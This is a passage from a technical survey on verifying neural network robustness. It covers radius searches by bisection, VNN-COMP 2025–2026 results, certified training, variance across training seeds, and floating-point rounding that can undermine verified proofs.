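The final interval contains 0.6. Each of the three proofs needs the five-node tree from the section on branch-and-bound. Each refutation needs only the root, because the input that minimises the linear bound is a counterexample. No query is exactly 0.6, so the tie convention makes no difference.

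If only finitely many distances are possible, bisection can find ε* exactly. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) studies networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 whose inputs are multiples of 1/q for a whole number q. In the ℓ1 norm, distances between such inputs are also multiples of 1/q, so the search can stop when L and U are 1/q apart. The paper suggests the same search for the related task of finding the smallest change that moves an input into a chosen class.

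### Searching with a relaxation alone

We can also run bisection with an incomplete verifier. For the example network, the root relaxation gives a lower bound of 1.2 − 3ε, which is positive only for ε below 0.4. From the same starting interval, the search fails to prove the property at 0.5, proves it at 0.25 and 0.375, and fails at 0.4375 and 0.40625. It ends with the interval from 0.375 to 0.40625. More queries would narrow the interval around 0.4, the upper limit on the radii this relaxation can prove, but would never reach 0.6.

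The lower end is a verified radius. The upper end is only the smallest ε at which the proof failed, and nobody has found a counterexample there. Reporting this interval as bounds on ε* would be wrong, since ε* lies outside it. To bound ε* from above, we need a counterexample, for instance from an attack.

Salman and colleagues used PGD for this purpose in the experiment described earlier. For MNIST networks trained using bounds from a relaxation, the upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of less than 1.5. The gap was larger for networks given ordinary or adversarial training.

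A failed relaxation can still prove robustness on a smaller ball. At ε = 0.5, the backward pass shows that the margin is at least 0.2 − x1 everywhere in the ball. This bound is positive wherever x1 is below 0.2, so the network is robust for every ε below 0.2. The failed query thus raises the lower end of the interval from 0 to 0.2 as well as reducing the upper end to 0.5. In general, if the bound for one rival class is a · x + c, the ℓ∞ distance from x0 to the nearest point where it reaches 0 is

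(a · x0 + c)/(|a1| + … + |ad|),

provided that the numerator is positive. The smallest such distance over all rivals gives the radius of the proved ball, up to the ε of the query.

Liu and colleagues use this partial result to shorten the search. For ℓ2 balls, ordinary bisection took 14 steps per image on their MNIST networks and 12 on their CIFAR-10 networks. With partial results, the averages ranged from 5.9 to 13.8 steps on MNIST and from 9.1 to 11.7 on CIFAR-10, depending mostly on how the network was trained. On several networks, the number of steps fell by less than 3%.

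Relaxation-based searches remain useful for networks too complex for exact methods. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, by Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), searches for the largest verified ε in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Here, ε limits how far the vector that represents a word may move.

### What to do when a query stays undecided

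Bisection needs a verdict from every query, and the queries closest to ε* are often the hardest to decide. Just below ε*, the lowest margin is barely positive, so only a very tight bound can prove the property. Just above it, the counterexamples may occupy only a tiny part of the ball. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* uses this to find difficult test queries. For each image, its procedure searches between 0 and 16/255, lowering ε after a refutation and raising it after a proof, and checks how many nodes the verifier explored.

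Suppose the verifier in the example times out for every ε between 0.55 and 0.61. The first three queries go as before, leaving the interval from 0.5 to 0.625, but the fourth, at 0.5625, times out. If we treat it as refuted, the verifier then proves robustness at 0.53125, and the search reports an interval from 0.53125 to 0.5625, which does not contain ε*. The lower end is still a verified radius. Treating the timeout as verified would be worse, because the search could then report a radius as verified without a proof.

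One fix is to keep L and U unchanged after a timeout and try a different ε. We can query halfway between L and the lowest undecided value, and halfway between the highest undecided value and U. In the example, this gives a proof at 0.53125 and another timeout at 0.59375. The search can stop with L = 0.53125 and U = 0.625, since each is now within δ of an undecided value. The interval is three times as wide as planned, but it contains ε*. Sometimes one of the new queries also settles the one that timed out, because a proof at a larger ε or a counterexample at a smaller ε also applies there.

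We can also lower U without running the verifier again. A refutation includes a counterexample, which may be closer to x0 than the ε of the query. If an attack on the ball with ε = 0.75 finds (0.65, 0.3), where the margin is −0.1, U can drop to 0.65. Moving this input straight towards x0 until the margin reaches 0 gives an even closer counterexample. Here the margin at (0.65t, 0.3t) is 1.2 − 1.3t, which is 0 at t ≈ 0.923, where the distance from x0 is 0.6. Searching along this line takes only a few runs of the network.

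In this case the line search finds ε* exactly, but in general it gives only an upper bound, since another counterexample may be closer in a different direction. It also cannot raise L, so an undecided query below ε* still needs a proof.

A third repair is to run several queries at once. If two run in parallel at ε = a and a larger ε = b, a proof at b also settles the query at a, and a counterexample at a also settles the query at b. The search can then stop the redundant query and start one at another radius. If one query gets stuck, the other can still narrow the interval.

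Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call this k-binary search, where k is the number of parallel queries. They divide the interval into k + 1 equal parts and query the k points between them. With k = 2, each complete round reduces the interval to a third instead of a half, so the search needs about 63% as many rounds (log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63), but total computation may rise.

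### Parallel queries on twelve MNIST networks

Bosman and colleagues tested the method on 12 fully connected ReLU networks with ordinary training. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images from MNIST, left out those that a network misclassified, and searched over 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, spaced 0.002 apart. The verifier was a version of De Palma and colleagues' branch-and-bound, with one processor core and a limit of one hour per query. The table gives the results for the training images:

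| Parallel queries (k) | Mean queries per search | Most queries in a search | Mean processor time | Mean elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 74 | 10,162 s | 9,781 s |
| 2 | 11.8 | 19 | 12,750 s | 6,717 s |
| 4 | 18.3 | 31 | 19,582 s | 5,574 s |
| 8 | 28.5 | 54 | 27,234 s | 4,433 s |
| 16 | 22.5 | 54 | 15,657 s | 5,878 s |

Ordinary bisection over 200 values would need at most eight queries if every query were decided. Undecided queries raised the average to 12.7, and one search needed 74. Across all values of k, 3,432 of the 107,495 queries timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory, an average of 1.68 failures per search.

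Running two queries in parallel reduced the elapsed time by 31% but increased the processor time by 25%. Running eight reduced the elapsed time by 55% but used 2.7 times as much processor time. With 16, the search took longer than with eight. Bosman and colleagues attribute the slowdown to memory, since each additional query leaves less for the others. Every value of k gave the same verified radii.

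The team defines the verification gap as the distance between the verified radius and the smallest refuted ε. When no query is left undecided, the gap is one grid step, which is 0.002 here. With k = 2, only 61 of the 2,301 searches on training and test images ended with an undecided value inside the gap.

On other networks this was far more common. Here Bosman and colleagues mostly used α,β-CROWN on graphics processors, again with a one-hour limit. They ran one query at a time because they could not reliably stop a running query when the result of another made it unnecessary. On convolutional MNIST networks, 73% to 100% of the test images had an undecided value inside the gap, and the average gap ranged from 0.006 to 0.053. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier settled no query for 30% of the images after ordinary training and for 51% to 62% after adversarial training. The reported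 radii for such networks are still valid lower bounds, but they may be far below ε*.

### Robustness distributions

After finding a radius for each of many images, we can plot the share of images whose radius is below each value of ε. Bosman and colleagues call this a robustness distribution. The curve gives the robust accuracy among correctly classified images at every ε, while an ordinary robustness test gives it at only one value of ε.

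The choice of ε can reverse the ranking of two networks. At ε = 0.012, the network `net` was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, compared with 93% for `relu_4_1024`. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% for `net` and 66% for `relu_4_1024`. A comparison at 0.012 alone would favour `net`, although `relu_4_1024` had the highest median radius of all 12 networks.

Images with a large radius in one network tended to have a large radius in others. The rank correlation between pairs of networks was moderate, averaging 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Robustness at an input therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the network.

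Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of radii for training and test images. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test also did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. This is weak evidence that the distribution is log-normal, since each test used only about 100 images, which may be too few to detect a moderate deviation. But when the team retrained two of the architectures on adversarial examples, using two methods for each, seven of the eight tests rejected the log-normal distribution.

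Kielhöfer and colleagues summarise a robustness distribution in one number, the robustness margin, which is different from the margin between two class scores. It depends on the failure rate σ that a user will accept. If σ is 5%, the robustness margin is the ε below which 5% of the radii lie, so the network is robust at that ε on the other 95% of the correctly classified images. When they estimated the robustness margin directly, they needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks. Assuming a log-normal distribution reduced this to 100, but the assumption may not hold for adversarially trained networks.

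### Minimising the distance directly

Instead of guessing values of ε, a solver can treat the distance as the quantity to minimise. Tjeng and colleagues write this as

minimise ‖x − x0‖ subject to x being a valid input that the network misclassifies.

The constraints are the mixed-integer encoding of the network from the section on unstable ReLUs, plus a condition that some other class gets the highest score. For the ℓ∞ norm, the formulation adds a variable t and requires |xi − x0i| ≤ t for every coordinate, and the solver minimises t. The ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms need no further integer variables. Tjeng and colleagues' tool, MIPVerify, found minimum distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

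We can follow this on the example network. The encoding needs bounds l and u for each ReLU, and these depend on a ball large enough to contain the nearest counterexample. Suppose that we already know the counterexample (0.6, 0), so U = 0.6 and both pre-activations lie between −1.2 and 1.2. Branch-and-bound now computes a lower bound on t in each subproblem and discards those where the bound is at least 0.6. The last column shows the same bounds if we know only that U = 1:

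| Node | Conditions | Lower bound on t, U = 0.6 | Lower bound on t, U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | z1 ≤ 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | z1 ≥ 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With U = 0.6, the solver needs five nodes to prove that ε* is exactly 0.6, while bisection explored 17 nodes and still left an interval of width 0.03. With U = 1, node 2 needs another split, so the tree has seven nodes. If the solver runs out of time, the lowest bound among its open subproblems is still a lower bound on ε*. For example, after the first split with U = 0.6, this bound rules out every counterexample closer than 0.3.

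The table also shows a disadvantage of direct minimisation, which has to use pre-activation bounds that remain valid out to U. Its root bound is 0 even with the best possible U, because the relaxation lets both ReLUs output 0.6 at the reference input itself. A query at a fixed ε of 0.35 uses the tighter pre-activation bounds of that smaller ball, and the root relaxation proves it without any splits.

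Minimising the distance to a counterexample can be much harder than finding the worst margin in a fixed ball. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports this difficulty for the ℓ1 distance, which it could minimise only for the smaller MNIST networks. The paper also considered only the rival class with the second-highest score at the reference input, so a counterexample from another class could be closer.

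Strong and colleagues modified Marabou to minimise distances while it searches over ReLU phases, and called the result MarabouOpt. They object to bisection because its queries take a lot of computation and overlap. MarabouOpt was faster than bisection with Marabou, but MIPVerify did better than MarabouOpt on some problems and worse on others.

Bosman and colleagues nevertheless chose bisection because it works with any verifier. Users can switch to a better verifier without changing the search, whereas direct minimisation requires changes inside the verifier.

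### Reusing work between radii

In the example, bisection builds the same five-node tree at radii 0.5, 0.5625 and 0.59375. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid some of this repetition by keeping conflict clauses from one query to the next. Each clause records a combination of ReLU phases for which the verifier has ruled out a counterexample.

A conflict records a combination of ReLU phases for which the verifier has ruled out a counterexample. It can be safely reused only at a smaller ε, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. A conflict found at a smaller ε may not hold at a larger one. At ε = 0.59375, the verifier rules out a counterexample with both ReLUs active, since the lowest margin in that case is 0.0125. At ε = 0.625, however, the input (0.625, 0) is such a counterexample. A verifier that kept the conflict from ε = 0.59375 would skip this input and could wrongly report that the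 network is robust at ε = 0.625.

This limits what bisection can reuse. After a proof at ε, every later probe is larger, so bisection can't reuse the conflicts from that proof. Probes after a refutation at ε are smaller and can use its conflicts, but the verifier may have found a counterexample before recording many. In the worked example, both refutations happen at the root, so there are no conflicts to reuse. Queries that time out can be a better source, because they may record many conflicts before the limit and the search often tries a smaller ε next.

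Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou. At each node, a SAT solver checks the phases fixed so far against the inherited clauses. It either closes the node or deduces the phases of further ReLUs. They then searched for the robust radius of 1,000 MNIST test images, to a precision of 0.001, on one fully connected network:

| Method | Radii found | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 160 | 315.6 s |
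| Reused conflicts | 185 | 233.5 s |

Reusing conflicts from earlier queries yielded 16% more radii and reduced the mean time by 26%, but over 80% of the searches remained unfinished with or without reuse. Each search recorded an average of 107 conflicts, which closed a node or fixed a phase only about eight times. Reuse reduced the mean time by 48% in a test that repeatedly divided an input region into smaller ones. Each new region in that test lies inside an earlier one, so its query can reuse all the conflicts from the earlier query.

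The verifier can reuse splits from one radius at a larger or smaller one. The leaves of a search tree cover every combination of signs, so they also cover a larger ball. To check radius 0.5625, the verifier can start from the three leaves of the tree for radius 0.5 and compute a new bound for each. All three bounds are 0.075, which completes the proof with three bounds instead of five. If a new bound is not positive, the verifier splits that leaf further.

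Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested this kind of reuse in SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer solver that can restart from an earlier search tree and its cutting planes. The earlier bounds and cuts all stay valid when ε falls, though they may be loose. If ε rises, some may become invalid, and the solver may have to reopen subproblems it had closed.

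SYMPHONY can often update a bound without solving a new linear program. A dual solution of a linear program gives a bound that depends linearly on the constants in the constraints and stays valid when only those constants change. In the example's leaf with both ReLUs active, the margin is 1.2 − 2x1 and the relevant constraint is x1 ≤ ε, so the bound is 1.2 − 2ε, which the solver can evaluate at any new ε.

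The tests used ten images and three fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per query. Each comparison paired two queries about the same image at different radii and measured the time for one of them, with and without information from the other:

| Network | Both results | Pairs | Mean time from scratch | Mean time with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mnist-net` | verified | 968 | 538 s | 16 s |
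| `mnist-net_256x2` | verified | 648 | 730 s | 83 s |
| `mnist-net_256x4` | verified | 164 | 503 s | 21 s |
| `mnist-net_256x2` | refuted | 120 | 142 s | 731 s |

Reusing the search tree reduced the mean time by 89% to 97% when both queries were verified. It also settled 170 queries that had timed out when solved from scratch, by starting from a verified query. But when both queries were refuted, 116 of the 120 became slower, and the mean time rose to about five times the original. A restarted solver has to work through an old tree, while a fresh search may find a counterexample quickly.

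The experiment also covered reuse between different images and different networks. Across all these cases, the paper reports that reuse solved 300 of the 474 queries that had timed out, but slowed down 301 of 1,128 cases by an average of 364%. Its detailed results instead show 212 slower cases among 2,455 pairs, so the overall rate of slowdowns is uncertain.

The large savings are relative to a slow baseline. SYMPHONY lacks the attacks and specialised bounds of a modern verifier, and Bosman and colleagues chose it because they could study its restarts in isolation. Running an attack before each query would probably avoid most of the slowdowns on refuted queries. The savings on verified queries may be smaller in a tool such as α,β-CROWN, which closes many subproblems quickly without an earlier tree. Bosman and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

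## Which problems current verifiers solve

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) provides the broadest evidence of which queries verifiers can settle within a time limit. Researchers have held it every year since 2020 and presented the latest results in Lisbon in July 2026.

### Rules and scoring

A benchmark in the competition is a set of related queries. Its proposer sets a time limit for each query, and the limits for one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. The limit is 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query and 20 seconds for each safeNLP query. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines that cost the same. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a machine with a 24 GB GPU, and the other three used one with 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU.

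Points for correct and wrong results follow the rules in the first section, and speed earns no bonus. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100 and the others receive a proportional share. A control-systems benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as safeNLP, which has 1,080. Teams may tune their tools to each benchmark, so the results show what experts can achieve with their own software. A newcomer using default settings might do worse.

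### Results in 2026

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. Ladner and colleagues report these results for six of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Verified | Refuted | Share of queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
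| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. On the 16 benchmarks where it settled any instances, it found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but completed only 34% as many proofs. So a standard attack is enough for most refutations in the competition, but most proofs need more than a single relaxation.

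α,β-CROWN also won the previous year's contest, with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The totals for the two years are not directly comparable because some benchmarks use new queries each time. In safeNLP, for example, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries in both years, but 647 were refutations in 2025 and 662 in 2026.

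ACAS Xu is better for measuring progress because its 186 queries stay the same. In 2017 they took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all of them within the 116-second limit. NNV settled 110 in 2025 and 177 in 2026.

### How large the networks are

For image classifiers, α,β-CROWN had these results in 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Verified | Refuted | Undecided |
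|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 0.07–0.08 million | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has no undecided queries, and the smallest networks have the most. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, which can leave most ReLUs stable, although others let all 150,528 input values change. Five tools settled all 32 queries in another benchmark, which includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs and mostly zero weights. Transformers are harder for their size because they multiply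 computed values together and apply softmax, so a verifier must relax these operations as well as ReLUs.

Commercial networks are usually much larger than the networks on which verifiers routinely settle robustness queries. The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same layout as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier from 2015, but takes images of only 32 × 32 pixels. The benchmark's vision transformers have two or three layers. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer from 2020, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many parameters as the benchmark's transformers. The language model GPT-3, also from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 46,000 times as many as the larger CIFAR-100 network.

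The competition's object detector is also a reduced version of YOLOv2, with a much smaller network replacing the main part. The queries require only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object. α,β-CROWN verified 66 of the 72 queries.

Verifiers can handle some properties of larger networks. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report applying a system based on α,β-CROWN's methods to a logistics model with 105.8 million parameters. As with VGG-16, this result is weak evidence about robustness queries on other networks of that size.

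### What makes a query hard

The number of unstable ReLUs may strongly affect verification time. In the comparison by Tjeng and colleagues described earlier, the digit classifier with 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs took almost 40 times as long to verify.

The Relusplitter benchmark increases this number on purpose. It rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the network still computes the same function. For example, suppose a ReLU is stably active because its pre-activation z lies between 1 and 3. Its output z is equal to

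2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of the new ReLUs are unstable. The correct verdict stays the same, but the verifier has more to split.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the benchmark's 220 queries and PyRAT settled 77. The 2026 benchmark used a different, easier selection of 120 queries, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all of them. SuperSimple completed 28 of the 96 proofs, so most of the proofs needed more than a single relaxation. These counts combine original and rewritten networks, and the rewritten ones get three times the time limit, so the counts do not isolate the effect of the added instability.

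Depth makes verification harder because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next. In the tests by Davis and colleagues described earlier, Marabou with the BaBSR rule settled about half as many queries on an MNIST network with 20 layers of 20 neurons as on one with two layers of 256, even though the shallower network has more ReLUs. The networks also differ in width and weights, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

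Width can have a similar effect. Ladner and colleagues compare networks of a standard seven-layer design, CNN-7, with wider versions. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 test images that α,β-CROWN proved robust or left undecided after 1,000 seconds:

| Data set and ε | Proved robust, CNN-7 | Undecided, CNN-7 | Proved robust, wide | Undecided, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
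| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier cannot show which of the two networks in the first row is more robust. The wider one looks less robust by almost six percentage points, but if all its undecided images are robust, its true figure is 74.61%, above the narrower one's highest possible value of 72.62%. Over all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries ran out of time, and these took almost 35 days of computing.

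The radius searches in the previous section showed that a query also becomes harder as ε approaches the robust radius. Extra time often helps little with such queries. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* notes that α,β-CROWN settled most of its 2025 competition queries within five minutes and few after that. Exponential growth of the search tree would produce this pattern, since doubling the time may allow only one more level of splits.

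### Why certified training helps, and what it costs

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including a verifier's bounds in the training objective. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to classify each training image correctly, and adversarial training does the same for the worst input that an attack finds in the ε-ball around the image. Certified training computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, often with interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to raise that bound.

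In the example network, let w be the weight of both ReLUs in B's score. The lowest margin on the ball is 1.2 − 2wε, while interval arithmetic gives 1.2 − 4wε. With w = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true minimum is 0.2 but the interval bound is −0.8, so the proof needs a tighter bound. Training on the interval bound favours smaller weights. At w = 0.5 and the same ε, the interval bound rises to 0.2, which proves the property without splits.

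The smaller weight also makes the network less sensitive to its input. At (0.75, 0), the original network outputs B, but with w = 0.5 the margin is 0.45 and the output is A. If B is the correct label, the change that makes the proof easier also introduces an error. Training on real images involves the same trade-off between tight bounds and the ability to distinguish similar classes.

In the experiments by Salman and colleagues described earlier, a fast relaxation came much closer to the exact solver's results on a network trained using bounds from a relaxation than on a normally trained one.

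The usual measure is certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the proportion of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness. An image the verifier leaves undecided therefore lowers certified accuracy. Papers in this area usually test CNN-7 at standard radii of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

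The networks in the last table were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines an adversarial objective with one based on interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, the CNN-7 networks have an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% for 2/255 and 57.19% for 8/255, while networks trained only for accuracy have exceeded 95% for years. Training for verified robustness therefore lowers accuracy by up to about 12 percentage points at the smaller radius and 38 at the larger one, although part of the difference comes from the larger architectures of the networks trained only for accuracy.

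Newer training methods have not removed this drawback. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains a network to imitate one that resists attacks. This method improves on earlier published results for both ordinary and certified accuracy on every benchmark tested except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it reaches 55.13% ordinary and 35.52% certified accuracy. That certified accuracy is almost the same as the MTL-IBP network's. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture instead of ReLUs, has the best certified accuracy at this radius.

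Results also depend on the training method and data set. Deshmukh and colleagues report that training with interval bounds gave 78% certified accuracy on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10, with 94% certified at small radii. The MTL-IBP results show that combining interval bounds with adversarial training can make them useful on CIFAR-10.

### Near-identical networks with different certified robustness

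Even networks trained in the same way can differ widely. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. Training stopped once each network reached 99.4% test accuracy. α,β-CROWN then tried to verify the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per query:

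| ε | Mean share verified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. The gap in certified robustness between the best and worst networks reached 83 points.

Measuring at ε = 0.007 makes the differences between networks look larger, because the mean share of images verified falls by about 30 percentage points for each 0.001 increase in ε between 0.006 and 0.008. A network whose radii are typically 0.001 (about 14%) smaller than another's could therefore score about 30 points lower. The gap would nearly disappear at a much smaller ε, where almost every image would be verified for both networks, or at a much larger one, where hardly any would. Median radii would give a more stable comparison. Timeouts may also contribute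 to the variation, because only proofs completed within five minutes count.

The researchers repeated the test with ten networks that detect frost in images of Mars. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. They also split the 100 images in half to see whether the same networks did best on both halves. On MNIST they did, with a correlation above 0.96, but on the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31. Choosing the best seed on one set of images may therefore not help on another.

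The paper compares this variation with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points. The comparison is a good reason to train several networks before claiming a small gain. However, it does not show that the published improvements are due to chance, because the ten networks had ordinary training and certified training may produce less variation.

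### How proposers choose the queries

A solved percentage depends heavily on which queries the proposer kept. If every ε were tiny, all tools would solve everything, and if every ε were far beyond the robust radius, an attack would refute every query. Proposers therefore look for queries between these extremes:

- For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. They kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total for CIFAR-100, to expose wrong proofs.
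- For the vision transformers, they removed easy proofs and also every image on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded.
- For a benchmark on power grids, they adjusted the size of the input change and the permitted error so that a simple attack would not find a counterexample.

This filtering can make a verifier look weaker than it would on ordinary test images. If CROWN proves robustness for half of all images and the benchmark contains only the other half, a tool that settles 80% of the benchmark would settle 90% of all images. The filter also explains why SuperSimple completed no proofs on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

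The certified-training benchmark shows how large the effect can be. Its 60 queries come from the six networks in the width comparison above. For each network, the proposer chose two queries that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 undecided, or 37%. It had left only 5% undecided of the 60,000 queries they were chosen from. The 37% measures progress on hard queries and overstates how often α,β-CROWN leaves a query on these networks undecided.

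On the vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN completed 123. ACT's lead is weak evidence that it handles transformers better, because the proposers had removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples, so the benchmark could hardly expose wrong proofs.

The results also depend on the mix of benchmarks. SafeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters each, supplies almost a third of all queries. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share of settled queries falls from 93.8% to 90.9%. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which gave it the advantage of knowing those problems before its competitors did. An outside team can still do well on them. On one, about the stability of a drone controller, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each settled all 80 queries, while no other tool settled more than nine.

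### Whether one verifier is enough

A verifier that settles fewer queries overall can still be useful if it settles some that the leading verifier cannot. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measured this by each verifier's marginal contribution, the number of additional queries a group of tools can settle once it includes that verifier. The strongest tools complemented each other, and none was consistently best. On fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN likewise each settled many queries that the other did not.

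The 2026 results give less support to this view. α,β-CROWN had the highest score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. On TinyImageNet it settled one query fewer than Vibecheck. On SoundnessBench it settled six more but lost points for one wrong result. ACT's lead on the transformers is doubtful for the reason given above. But benchmark totals do not show whether two tools settled the same queries. Two verifiers that each settle 80 of 100 queries might together settle anywhere from 80 to 100.

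One reason for the change may be that the leading tools now combine methods that used to be in separate, complementary tools. α,β-CROWN uses attacks, optimised bounds, branch-and-bound and cutting planes, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Vibecheck also combines several kinds of bounds with mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound.

PyRAT and α,β-CROWN still differ in speed. On the first 46 ACAS Xu queries, all of which hold, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per query and was often slightly faster than α,β-CROWN. On the next five, which have counterexamples, α,β-CROWN took less than half a second per query and PyRAT took 2 to 6 seconds. Running both tools in parallel and stopping at the first verdict would save time on both kinds of query but would require more hardware.

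## How far a verdict can be trusted

Anyone can check a refutation by running the network once on the reported counterexample, but a proof cannot be confirmed this way. Its reliability depends on whether the verifier correctly read the network, computed its bounds and closed each branch of the search tree. A "verified" result can be wrong because of rounding, because the deployed network computes differently from the one analysed, or because the verifier has a bug.

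Even a refutation can be ambiguous when the margin is close to 0. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples from the 2025 competition violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10^−6. The tolerance raised α,β-CROWN's score to the maximum. NeuralSAT lost about 70 points, and its accepted proofs fell from 1,382 to 1,370, presumably because newly accepted counterexamples contradicted some of them.

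### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after almost every operation. Single precision, the usual format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits.

The example network shows the effect just below its robust radius of 0.6. Let ε be the largest single-precision number below 0.6, which is about 0.59999996. In real arithmetic the lowest margin is 1.2 − 2ε, or about 7 × 10^−8, so the property holds. Now run the network in single precision at x1 = 0.59999996 and x2 = 0.50000012:

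- z1 = x1 + x2 is 1.10000008, which rounds up to 1.10000014.
- z2 = x1 − x2 is 0.09999985 and needs no rounding.
- B's score is the sum of these, 1.19999999, which rounds up to 1.20000005.
- Single precision also stores A's score of 1.2 as 1.20000005.

The classes tie, so the computed result at this input violates a property that was correctly proved for the real-valued network. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, class A scores higher at the same input.

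Rounding the weights for storage can also change the verdict. Single precision stores 1.2 slightly too high, which moves the robust radius to 0.60000002, so the property holds at ε = 0.6 even if ties count as counterexamples. Double precision stores 1.2 slightly too low, so the property fails at ε = 0.6.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures in trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could still prove robustness but would fail if the brightness factor were reduced by another 10^−7. The lowest margin in the ball was then almost 0. Starting from a point with nearly that margin, they made random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 per pixel until the running network misclassified the image. This works because rounding makes the scores fluctuate even when no ReLU changes state.

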